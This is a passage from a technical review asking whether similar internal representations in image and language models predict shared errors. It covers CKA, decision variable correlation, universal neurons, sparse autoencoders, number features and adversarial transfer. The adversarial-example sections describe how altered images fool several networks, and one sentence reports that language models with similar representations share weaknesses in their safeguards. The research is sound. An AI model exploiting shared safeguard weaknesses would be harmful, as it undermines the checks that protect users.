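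| Jaccard similarity of neighbours | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Rank similarity of neighbours | 0.30 | 0.56 | −0.15 |
| Soft matching of neurons | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| GULP | 0.38 | −0.30 | 0.07 |

Among all 24 measures, the highest correlations for the three networks were 0.63, 0.56 and 0.45, so the best measure for each network accounts for only about 40, 31 and 20 percent of the variation in ranks. The best measure is different for each network. Soft matching is the best for ResNet-18 but useless for BERT. On BERT, pairs that are more similar under GULP tend to disagree more, even though GULP has an appealing theoretical link to predictions.

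Picking the best of 24 measures inflates the correlation. If the 45 pairs were independent and the measures were unrelated to disagreement and to each other, the highest of the 24 correlations would still average about 0.3. Based on results across all the networks in the benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues recommend Jaccard similarity (a version of neighbour overlap) for predicting disagreement between image models. For language models they recommend distance correlation, which, like CKA, compares all pairs of inputs.

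The networks differed only in their seed, so that differences in architecture or data would not confound the comparison. The correlations therefore describe networks that are very similar to each other. Networks from different developers differ much more in their activations and outputs, which could make the correlation stronger. But shared ancestry, size or accuracy might then cause the correlation.

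Almudévar and Ortega's stitching experiments help explain why the correlations are modest. Stitching almost always preserved accuracy when two representations were nearly equivalent, but it also often did so when their similarity was low. If disagreement follows the same pattern, only very high similarity scores would help predict it, and a single correlation coefficient can't show that.

Better similarity measures may track disagreement more closely. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, treat similarities between inputs as step probabilities in a random walk, then combine several layers by alternating the walk between them. They report the best results so far on the ReSi benchmark for predicting output differences in both language and vision. They also cite a separate benchmark by Bo and colleagues (2024), which judges similarity measures by how well they correspond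 to models' behaviour.

### Only the direction the task uses

Most of these measures compare entire representations, including directions that have no effect on the answer. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compare only the direction that separates two classes. To compare two networks on cats and dogs, they reduce each network's activations to 25 dimensions and find the axis that best separates the cats from the dogs. An image's position along that axis is its *decision variable*. Decision variable correlation (DVC) is the correlation between the two networks' decision variables over images of the same class, averaged over all classes and pairs of classes.

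The correlation must be measured within a class, because any two competent networks would correlate strongly over cats and dogs together just by separating the two classes. The correlation among cats alone is high only if both networks represent the same cats as doglike.

In the earlier brightness example, CKA was nearly the same whether the errors were independent or identical. DVC is measured along the axis that separates cats from dogs, which does not depend on brightness. Before any correction for noise, DVC is therefore 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they are identical.

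Estimates of the axis are noisy, and noise lowers correlations. To correct for this, Qian and colleagues split each network's neurons into two halves, *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> for one network and *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> for the other, and compute

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{\left[\rho(A_1,B_1)\,\rho(A_1,B_2)\,\rho(A_2,B_1)\,\rho(A_2,B_2)\right]^{1/4}}{\left[\rho(A_1,A_2)\,\rho(B_1,B_2)\right]^{1/2}}$$

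where each *ρ* is a correlation between decision variables. The denominator is how well each network's halves agree with each other, which limits how well they could agree with another network's.

Their main purpose was to compare networks with the visual cortex of monkeys, using 3,200 images of eight kinds of objects. The 43 networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, were about as similar to one another as two monkeys were, with a similarity score of around 0.57. Training on the same photographs had not led all the networks to the same solution, and networks from the same family were more alike than networks from different families.

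Across pairs of networks, DVC also correlated strongly with error consistency, the measure of shared errors that Geirhos and colleagues had used. However, Qian and colleagues computed error consistency from new linear readouts trained on the activations, not from the networks' own outputs. This weakens the result, because both measures then describe linear readouts of the same activations, which makes some correlation almost inevitable.

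Qian and colleagues also reanalysed data from Geirhos and colleagues' line of work, and their results suggest why networks can share errors without sharing representations. The original analysis combined the probabilities of related narrow ImageNet classes into broad categories. On images reduced to edges, this made the networks strongly prefer certain categories. When Qian and colleagues used newly trained readouts instead, the networks' error consistency fell to levels in line with DVC. So at least some of the shared errors came from how the researchers converted probabilities into categories. These errors are still joint failures for anyone who relies on the classifiers as they are, but similar representations do not explain them.

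The same study notes that if two models' accuracies differ by *d*, their error consistency cannot exceed (1 − *d*)² / (1 + *d*²). With a difference of 30 percentage points, the maximum is 0.45, even if the better model fails only where the worse one does.

The most similar networks in the study were nine that had been adversarially trained to make them harder to fool. Their average DVC was 0.69, even though their architectures differed. If decision variables follow a normal distribution and each readout misclassifies 10 percent of the images in a class, a DVC of 0.69 gives an error correlation of about 0.40. Both would then fail on about 4.6 percent of those images, compared with 1 percent if they failed independently.

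### Robust networks with similar representations and different answers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. Adversarial training looks for the most damaging alteration below some size *ε* and trains the network on the result:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta}\;\mathcal{L}\left(f(x+\delta),y\right)\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

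Here *x* is the input, *y* its correct label, *f* the network and 𝓛 the training loss. A larger *ε* makes the network more robust but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

In "If you've trained one you've trained them all", Jones and colleagues (2022) claimed that this kind of training leads different networks to similar representations, whatever their architecture or random starting point. Their evidence came from robust ImageNet classifiers and relied largely on CKA. If they were right and similar representations implied similar outputs, robust networks should give increasingly similar answers.

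Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, found that similarity scores do not track disagreement. On the full ImageNet dataset with 1,000 classes, they compared up to seven architectures at each of five levels of robustness, from standard training to *ε* = 3. As robustness increased, the representations at the last hidden layer became more similar by CKA, Procrustes distance, Jaccard similarity and a measure of topology, but the networks chose the same label less often.

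Part of that drop comes from lower accuracy. A ResNet-50 classified 75.8 percent of photographs correctly after standard training but only 62.8 percent at *ε* = 3, so robust networks have fewer correct answers to agree on. Klabunde and colleagues checked whether the growing differences in accuracy between networks forced agreement down, and found that much higher agreement was still possible. But they also report that agreement rose with robustness when measured relative to the range between its theoretical minimum and maximum. They give this result little weight because the minimum assumes an implausible arrangement of errors.

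This qualification matters a lot for correlated failure because raw agreement can fall while errors become more alike. As an invented example, suppose two standard networks are each 75 percent accurate and agree on 78 percent of photographs, while two robust networks are each 60 percent accurate and agree on 70 percent. With 1,000 possible labels, independent networks would almost never agree on a wrong one, so chance agreement is about 56 percent for the standard pair and 36 percent for the robust pair. Chance-adjusted agreement is then (0.78 − 0.56) / 0.44 = 0.50 for the standard pair and (0.70 − 0.36) / 0.64 = 0.53 for the robust pair. The study's result is about raw agreement, so it leaves open whether robust networks' errors became more or less correlated.

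The rise in representational similarity did not hold up on other datasets either. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, only Jaccard similarity correlated significantly with robustness. The absolute level of similarity was high on the ImageNet subset and low on CIFAR-10.

A different comparison gave more consistent results. Klabunde and colleagues altered a photograph of one class until a network gave it nearly the same representation as a target photograph of another class. The altered image contains mainly the features of the target that the network uses. When they showed this image to a second network, the two networks' representations of it were more similar the more robust the networks were. This held on all three datasets. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) similarly reports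 that, after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, even networks with different architectures mostly ignored the same changes to an image. So robust networks seem to rely on similar features, even where their representations of ordinary photographs don't become more similar as robustness increases.

Klabunde and colleagues then tested whether the networks' representations were similar on most photographs but different on those where their answers differed. For the most robust ImageNet networks, they measured similarity separately on photographs where the answers matched and where they differed. By all three global measures, representations were more similar where the answers differed. Jaccard similarity was lower there, but by less than one neighbour out of ten. The global result may not mean much, because a score over a subset also depends on how many images it contains and how varied they are.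 Still, the comparison gives no sign that large representational differences explain the disagreements.

Klabunde and colleagues then tested the remaining possible explanation, the readouts. They discarded each network's final layer and trained a new linear one on the same representations, using the same simple procedure for every network. The new readouts were less accurate, which would normally reduce agreement, but they agreed with each other more than the original readouts of either robust or standard networks did. The only exceptions were pairs involving the weak ResNet-18 readouts. The researchers suspect that representations settle late in training, leaving the original readouts too little time to converge, but they did not test this.

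The experiment shows that much of the disagreement came from unnecessary differences between readouts. It also suggests that greater agreement can have a downside, since networks that agree more but are less accurate probably fail together more often. The result is also consistent with the high DVC of robust networks, because DVC also replaces each network's own readout with one fitted in the same way.

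### Language models on hard and easy problems

Usama and Chang made the most direct comparison so far between language models' representations and their successes and failures. Their main set had 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and they added two more with 70 and 72 billion. The models answered 800 problems, 200 each from GSM8K (mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (commonsense). They recorded each model's activations at the last token of each problem, just before the model began to answer.

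Usama and Chang called a problem hard if at most four of the 14 models solved it and easy if at least ten did. Average CKA over the 91 pairs of models was 0.897 on the 201 hard problems and 0.830 on the 224 easy ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584, and the pattern held when the two larger models were included. Usama and Chang conclude that models converge most on the problems they fail to solve, contrary to what the Platonic hypothesis would suggest.

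This result appears to support a link between similar representations and joint failure, since hard problems are defined as those that most models fail. But when the researchers split the problems separately for each pair of models, CKA was higher where the two models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same one (0.906). It was highest where both were wrong (0.959). Together, these results would mean that models with similar representations fail on the same problems but do not choose the same wrong answers.

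There are several reasons to doubt that the differences come from success and failure, and one is that the sets may contain different mixes of problems. Any two models can tell a mathematics problem from a commonsense one, so a set that mixes benchmarks evenly will tend to have a high CKA. The hard and easy sets may not contain the same mix. The sets with matching and different answers may also differ, because wrong answers to open-ended mathematics problems rarely match. The gap between hard and easy problems was 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and 0.007 in commonsense, and it reversed to −0.122 in mathematics. The average of the four is 0.02, less than a third of the 0.067 gap for all problems together.

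Usama and Chang explain the reversal in mathematics differently. They argue that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, whereas other subjects allow many. They acknowledge that they devised this explanation after seeing the result.

The number of problems also affects CKA. By the formula given earlier for random noise, two unrelated layers of 3,072 neurons would have a CKA of about 0.97 on 100 problems, 0.94 on 201 and 0.93 on 224. Real activations vary along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but without a shuffled baseline we can't tell how much of 0.897 or 0.830 is due to chance. The two sets are too close in size for this to explain the gap between their scores. Set size could matter more in the comparison by answers, where it varies from pair to pair.

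Untrained versions of the models were more similar to one another than the trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612 over all 800 problems and a neighbour overlap of 0.592 against 0.435. Untrained models have random weights, so their similarity can come only from the inputs and the architecture. A useful control would be to compare them on the hard and easy problems separately. If they showed the same gap as the trained models, it would have to come from the wording or length of the problems rather than from anything the models had learned.

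Usama and Chang propose that hard problems make models spread their attention over more of the text, so that their representations become similar averages of the whole text. In six models, attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models solved. But attention can also spread further in longer texts, and problem length differs across the four benchmarks, so this correlation may again reflect the mix of problems.

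Their second main finding is that similarity between models falls after a "decision stage", the first layer in each model where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this stage and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. This would fit the idea that models encode a problem in the same way and then answer it differently.

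The drop is hard to interpret, however. In another of the study's analyses, CKA was 0.917 for deep layers, which is difficult to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision. Late layers also prepare the next token, so if one model tends to begin its reply with "The" and another with a letter, their late representations can differ greatly even if they go on to give the same answer.

The probe is weak. Trained on one model and tested on another, it was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. It could gain those 3 points by detecting which benchmark a problem came from. The researchers then removed the directions that the probe used. This changed only 1.5 percent of answers on the five problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5 percent in a larger test with eight models. They conclude that models share information about correctness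 without using it. But directions that barely predict whether an answer will be right may not be the ones that determine which answer the model gives, so removing them is a poor test of whether shared representations matter.

Even a flawless comparison of hard and easy problems would not show which models fail together. Suppose models A and B have a CKA of 0.95 on hard problems and 0.88 on easy ones, while A and C have 0.85 and 0.78. Both pairs are more similar on hard problems, as in the study. That pattern doesn't show whether A shares more errors with B than with C, which is what someone choosing a second model cares about.

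The similarity between two models can vary from input to input, which an average for each pair conceals. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, measured how many of a photograph's 50 nearest neighbours different image models had in common. A small network given only one model's representation could predict this overlap, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.77 between predicted and actual values. Models therefore share consistently fewer neighbours for some photographs than for others, and a test of individual inputs could measure whether errors are more or less correlated on the photographs with low overlap.

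### The missing comparison of language-model pairs

It is not established whether pairs of language models with more similar representations share more errors after controlling for accuracy and ancestry. Kim and colleagues controlled for both but had no activations. Tieman and Markou also had no activations, and Usama and Chang compared groups of problems instead of pairs of models.

A suitable test would fit an equation such as

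$$\kappa_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1s_{ij}+\beta_2(a_i+a_j)+\beta_3|a_i-a_j|+\beta_4f_{ij}+u_i+u_j+\epsilon_{ij}$$

where *κ<sub>ij</sub>* is the chance-corrected error overlap of models *i* and *j*, *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the similarity of their representations, and *a<sub>i</sub>* and *a<sub>j</sub>* are their accuracies. The term *f<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if the models belong to the same family and 0 otherwise. The terms *u<sub>i</sub>* and *u<sub>j</sub>* allow for models that tend to share errors with every other model, and *ε<sub>ij</sub>* is what remains. The number of interest is *β*<sub>1</sub>.

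The difference in accuracy needs its own term because it limits how high error consistency can go. Researchers should compute the similarity score on inputs other than the test questions, use layers they chose in advance, and correct the score for chance. It would help to include both a global score and one like DVC that is restricted to the directions the task uses. If only the restricted score predicted shared errors, that would explain why global scores do so poorly.

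The number of models limits such a test more than the number of pairs does, so the uncertainty has to be estimated by resampling whole models, as Tieman and Markou did for their individual benchmarks. The sample also needs many families. With only a few, most of the variation in similarity would be between same-family and different-family pairs, and the regression could hardly separate *β*<sub>1</sub> from *β*<sub>4</sub>. If *β*<sub>1</sub> fell to zero once family was in the equation, the score would only indicate whether models were related. That could still reveal undisclosed ancestry, but it would not help in choosing among unrelated models.

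## Shared features and shared vulnerabilities

Similarity scores for whole representations may miss the cause of shared failures, because a single shared feature can be enough to produce them. Suppose most of the foxes in a training set of photographs stand in snow. Snow then helps a network recognise foxes, so two separately trained networks may both learn to use it. Both may then label a dog in the snow a fox, even if the rest of their representations differ.

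Training favours any feature that predicts the right answers in the training data, whether or not it does so elsewhere. If networks converge on useful features for that reason, they should converge on misleading ones too. This is the strongest argument for expecting convergence to produce shared failures.

One such feature can account for most joint failures. Suppose snow misleads both networks on 3 percent of photographs, and each errs independently on 5 percent of the rest. Each network then has an error rate of 7.85 percent. They fail together on 3.2 percent of photographs, compared with 0.6 percent for independent networks with the same error rate, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. But the snow feature may be one direction among thousands, so CKA might hardly change if one network stopped encoding it.

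### The universality claim

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that similar features, connected by weights in similar ways, form across different models and tasks, a claim known as universality. Their best examples were two kinds of neurons found in four image classifier architectures: curve detectors, which respond to curved edges at a particular angle, and high-low frequency detectors, which respond to boundaries between smooth and finely patterned areas. But these are simple features from early layers, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence "anecdotal".

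Two features can correlate strongly and still respond differently to some inputs. One network might have a detector for fur texture and another a detector for dogs' bodies. Both detectors would respond to most photographs of dogs, so a comparison on ordinary photographs would match them. A fur coat would activate only the texture detector, so only the first network would be at risk of mistaking the coat for a dog.

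In one network, the researchers went beyond correlation by tracing the weights from the curve detectors to the next layers. They found that circle and spiral detectors take input from the curve detectors as expected, which is evidence that the network uses the feature. To establish universality, they wrote, they would need to show the same connections in many models, which they had not yet done.

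### Matching individual neurons

The simplest way to look for shared features is to compare neurons one by one. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this for five models that differed only in their random seed. They ran all five on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most. The best match among tens of thousands of neurons can be high by chance, so they subtracted a baseline:

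$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\left(\max_j\rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j\bar\rho_{i,j}^{\,m}\right)$$

Here *M* is the set of the four other models, *ρ* is the correlation between neuron *i* and neuron *j* of model *m*, and *ρ̄* is the correlation between neuron *i* and a random mixture of the neurons in one layer of model *m*. They called a neuron universal if this excess was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge has no principled basis.

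Only about 1.3 percent of the neurons in GPT2-medium (1,253 of 98,304) passed the test for universality. The share was similar in Pythia-160m and 4.2 percent in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues chose models with the same architecture and training data because these were the most likely to share neurons, so models from different developers would probably share fewer. The universal neurons usually had a clear role. For example, one responds to medical text, and another makes the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050.

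The models can share many features despite these low figures, because a feature is usually a direction rather than a single neuron. Suppose one network has a neuron for ear shape and another for snout length, while a second network has one neuron that responds to their sum and another that responds to their difference. If the two properties vary independently and by the same amount, no neuron in one network correlates with any neuron in the other at more than 0.71. If the second network spread 1,024 such features evenly over 1,024 neurons, the best correlation would be about 0.03. The networks would still encode the same features, and their CKA could be 1.

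*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and tested whether they use the neurons they share. These universal neurons appeared early, and over 80 percent of them remained universal at later stages. Disabling them significantly increased the models' loss and changed their output probabilities, so the models depend on these neurons. But a rise in average loss doesn't show which inputs a model would get wrong, or whether all five would get the same ones wrong.

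### Matching features with sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to match. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Sparse autoencoders, the small networks mentioned earlier, try to separate such mixtures. An autoencoder turns a model's activation vector *x* into a much longer list *h*, then reconstructs the original vector from that list:

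$$h=\sigma(Wx+b),\qquad \hat x=W'h$$

where *σ* is a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts *W*, *W*′ and *b* to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping most entries of *h* at zero. Each entry of *h* is then a candidate feature, and the corresponding column of *W*′ is its direction in the model's activation space.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same text through two models, each with its own autoencoder, and paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlated with it most. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or blank space, pairs whose most strongly activating tokens had no word in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. About 20 percent of pairs typically remained.

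That figure doesn't measure the share of features that the models have in common, because the filters discard some genuine matches, such as features for punctuation, and may keep pairs that correlate only weakly. Lan and colleagues used the remaining pairs to test whether the two models arrange their features alike. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, a version of canonical correlation analysis gave a similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired features at random. The distances between features agreed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.195. The main comparisons were all between models of the same family, such as two Gemma or two Llama models, so they provide little evidence about models from different developers.

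A failure to find a match may also come from the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of about 131,000 features were shared across seeds. The mismatches could not reflect a difference between models because there was only one language model. Paulo and Belrose conclude that autoencoders are a useful way to break down activations but do not provide a complete list of the features a model uses.

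A newer tool, the crosscoder, learns one list of features for two models. It combines both models' activations on a token into a single list *h*, then reconstructs each model's activations from it with a separate matrix. Researchers count a feature as shared if its direction has a similar length in both matrices, and as specific to one model if its direction almost vanishes in the other model's matrix.

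A crosscoder avoids the need to match two separate lists of features, but its design can bias the count of shared features in either direction. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that standard crosscoders favour shared features, because training rewards features that help reconstruct both models. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that one common way of keeping *h* sparse can cause the opposite error, making shared features look specific to one model.

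Another limitation of autoencoders and crosscoders is that they learn to reconstruct activations, which can include information that the rest of the model does not use. A match between two models therefore shows at most that both encode a feature.

### Number features as a worked case

Numbers offer a good test of the argument, because language models encode them in a similar way and arithmetic errors are easy to score. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, took the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, the vectors that each model starts from, and looked for patterns that repeat as one counts upwards. A pattern that repeats every 2 numbers can separate even from odd, and one that repeats every 10 can follow the last digit. To measure the strength of a pattern with period *T*, they compared the embeddings *e*(*n*) of *N* numbers with waves that repeat every *T* numbers.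 The strength is

$$P_T=\frac1N\left(\Big\lVert\sum_n \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\right)e(n)\Big\rVert^2+\Big\lVert\sum_n \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\right)e(n)\Big\rVert^2\right)$$

Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out in every text-trained model examined, including transformers (the usual design for language models) from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, models with other designs, and word embeddings that predate modern language models.

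Fu and colleagues then asked whether a linear readout could recover a number's parity or last digit from its embedding. They trained several models with roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM in the table is an older design that processes text one token at a time, and Gated DeltaNet is a recent design that also does so. The last row represents each number only by how often it occurs in the training text. A score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

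| Source of the number representation | Even or odd | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | near 0 | near 0 |
| Frequency in the text | near 0 | near 0 |

All four show clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and the LSTM's period-10 pattern is stronger than the transformer's. The frequency row helps explain how a pattern can be strong without being informative. Round numbers are common in text, so frequency tends to jump at every tenth number, but a number's frequency doesn't show whether it ends in 3 or 7.

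Fu and colleagues also proved that a repeating pattern is necessary but not sufficient for a linear readout to recover the last digit. In one of their examples, the embedding is a single number, *e*(*n*) = 5*r* + *Bm*, where *r* is the last digit of *n* and *m* is *n* without that digit. If *B* is 0.03, all numbers ending in 7 have embeddings between 35 and 38, and all numbers ending in 8 have embeddings between 40 and 43, so a linear readout can separate the ten endings. If *B* is 31, the embeddings of 7, 17 and 27 are 35, 66 and 97, with embeddings of numbers with other endings in between. The best linear readout is then right only about 11 percent of the time, although the period-10 pattern is just as strong.

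The frequency of numbers in the training text can be enough to produce peaks in a transformer's embeddings. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the peaks remained, but the last digit could no longer be read from the embeddings. Two models could therefore share these peaks because round numbers are equally common in their training texts, even if they have learned nothing else in common about numbers.

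Linear readouts recovered a number's parity and last digit almost perfectly in eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The models differed more on remainders that can't be determined from the last digit. For the remainder after division by 7, DeepSeek-V3 scored 84 and the other seven models scored near chance.

If models rely on these features in arithmetic, their wrong answers should tend to have the right last digit. For example, 347 + 285 is 632, and a model that encodes the last digit more precisely than the overall size should answer 622 or 642 more often than 631. Two models with the same features should share this tendency, but they could still give different wrong answers, because 622 and 642 both have the right last digit.

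Fu and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they did not compare arithmetic errors across models. Shared errors would not show that shared features caused them, since anyone who forgets to carry the ten from 7 + 5 also gets 622, however they represent numbers. A better test would alter the last-digit feature in each model and check whether the wrong answers change in the same way.

The transformer trained on ordinary text learned addition faster than the one trained on text with randomised numbers, as we would expect if readable number features help with arithmetic. But randomising the numbers also removed every other link between numbers and the surrounding text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of those features.

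Another of their experiments shows that a shared task doesn't guarantee shared features. They trained transformers from scratch on addition alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits and the models received them in three-digit pieces, different training runs learned the same periodic features. When each number and sum fitted in a single token, the features varied with the random seed and the training algorithm. With one algorithm, two runs with the same architecture and data but different seeds had very different error rates, because one learned to add unseen pairs and the other never did.

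### Adversarial images that fool several networks

Adversarial examples, the slightly altered images described earlier, provide more direct evidence of shared errors. An image altered to fool one network often fools others, even if they have different architectures and were trained on separately sampled data. Researchers call this *transfer*.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain transfer by features that predict the right label but are easy to reverse. Suppose there are two labels, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, and a feature *f* assigns a number to each image *x*. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the most damaging alteration from an allowed set Δ(*x*):

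$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma>0$$

A fragile feature correlates with the label, but a small change to the input can break that correlation. For example, cats' fur might usually have a faint texture that dogs' fur usually lacks, and an invisible change to the pixels can add or remove it. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish fragile features from robust ones, because only the correlation with the label affects the loss.

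To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, chose another class such as "cat", and altered the photograph slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat. To a person it still looked like a dog, but they labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In one version they chose each new class at random. In another, every class had a fixed replacement, so that all dogs became cats, for example. The table gives the new network's accuracy in percent:

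| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered photographs, fixed new labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The result for fixed labels is more convincing than the result for random labels, although the accuracy is lower. With random labels, the alterations may slightly strengthen visible features of the new class, which a network can learn a little from. With fixed labels, the visible features point to the wrong answer, so a network that relied on them would classify ordinary dogs as cats. An accuracy of 43.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for chance on CIFAR-10, is therefore strong evidence that the network learned from the fragile features.

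The alterations must have contained patterns that occur in the data, not just quirks of the network that produced them, because a new network learned something true about ordinary photographs from them. Other networks can use the same patterns to improve their accuracy, and an alteration that reverses those patterns will tend to fool any network that does.

Ilyas and colleagues checked this by using a ResNet-50 to alter photographs, then training five architectures on the altered photographs with fixed labels. The more accurate an architecture became on ordinary photographs, the more often adversarial images made for the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. So the architectures that learned most from the ResNet-50's fragile features were also the most likely to share its errors. The relationship is uncertain because they tested only five architectures.

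Attacks don't always transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed alterations that don't transfer and found that a network couldn't learn a good classifier from them. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' explanation, since alterations that contain no real features of the data should neither transfer nor help a network learn to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for images that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights. If an attack relies on such a blind spot, its failure to transfer doesn't show that two networks share no fragile features.

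Adversarial transfer is the clearest case in which a shared feature appears to produce a shared error, but it involves inputs designed to cause errors. On ordinary photographs, fragile features usually support the right answer, which is why networks learn them. Transfer rates therefore don't show how often two networks fail together when nobody is attacking them. Removing fragile features also doesn't make networks rely on different features from each other, since the robust networks discussed earlier still seem to use similar ones.

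For language models, a 2025 study found that models with more similar representations tend to share weaknesses in their safeguards.

### A feature present, used and misleading

A shared feature can cause a shared error only if both models encode it, both use it, and it misleads both on the same input. Each condition needs its own evidence. Suppose four networks encode ear shape and fur texture identically. Each multiplies the two values by its own weights, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. An ordinary cat has a value of 1 for both features. An adversarial alteration changes the texture value to −1 and leaves the ear value at 1.

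| Network | Weight on ears | Weight on texture | Score for ordinary cat | Score for altered cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Matching features would show that all four networks encode texture, and their representations have a CKA of 1. But network D doesn't use texture, so removing the feature would leave its output unchanged. Removing it from the other three would lower their scores for an ordinary cat, which is evidence that they use it. Even so, the alteration fools only A and B, because C gives more weight to the ears.

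Whether C shares the error also depends on the photograph. If the ears are partly hidden and have a value of only 0.3, the altered cat's score in network C is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and C classifies it as "dog", as A and B do. To find out which errors two networks share, researchers therefore have to change the feature in many different inputs and compare both networks' outputs for each one.

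## Models that match on test data and fail differently elsewhere

A similarity score compares two networks only on the inputs researchers ran through them. If two features nearly always occur together in those inputs, a network that relies on one will look much like a network that relies on the other.

Suppose network A has a single neuron for ear shape and network B has one for fur texture. Each neuron is 1 for the cat version of its feature and −1 for the dog version, and each network outputs "cat" if its neuron is positive. On a test set of half cats and half dogs, ear shape always matches the animal and fur texture matches it 99 percent of the time, so A is 100 percent accurate and B is 99 percent accurate. CKA, which for single neurons is the squared correlation, is 0.96.

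Suppose B's neuron takes either value at random on photographs of wet animals, whose fur has lost its texture. On these photographs, A is still always right, B is right half the time, and CKA is 0, although neither network has changed. If wet animals made up 2 percent of the test set, CKA over the whole set would still be 0.92, which would give little warning of B's failures.

### From one dataset to another

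*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) tested how well similarity scores carry over between real datasets. The study computed linear CKA for every pair of 64 image models on each of 23 datasets, which ranged from everyday objects to flowers, aircraft and medical images. It then correlated the 2,016 scores from one dataset with those from another. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model pairs keep their relative positions, even if every score is lower on one of the datasets.

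The correlation between model-similarity scores on different datasets averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the scores on one dataset typically account for about 57 percent of the variation in the scores on another. Pairs of models mostly keep the same order across datasets, but their scores often change. Scores from aircraft and medical images matched those from other datasets least, so comparing two models on everyday photographs is a poor guide to how similar they are on medical scans.

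How consistent the models' relative similarities were across datasets depended more on training objective than on architecture or size. They were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least consistent between ordinary classifiers and models trained on images and text. Ciernik and colleagues suspect that learning explicit categories ties a representation to those categories. They also found that middling similarity scores varied more between datasets than very high or very low ones.

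The link between similarity and performance also depended on the dataset. On a flower dataset, models with more similar representations had more similar accuracies. On ImageNet the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs contain more contextual clues, which give models more ways to classify them correctly. Models that classify images in different ways may also make different errors, but we can't tell from a difference in accuracy whether they do.

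Agreement between outputs may carry over better to new data. Ciernik and colleagues cite Baek and colleagues (2022) as finding that pairs of ImageNet classifiers that agree more often than other pairs on images like the training data usually also do so on images unlike it. That helps in choosing between pairs, but all the pairs could still disagree far more on the new images than on the old ones.

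### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found models that match on one test and differ on another. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Every run used the same pretrained weights and training examples, and only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier differed.

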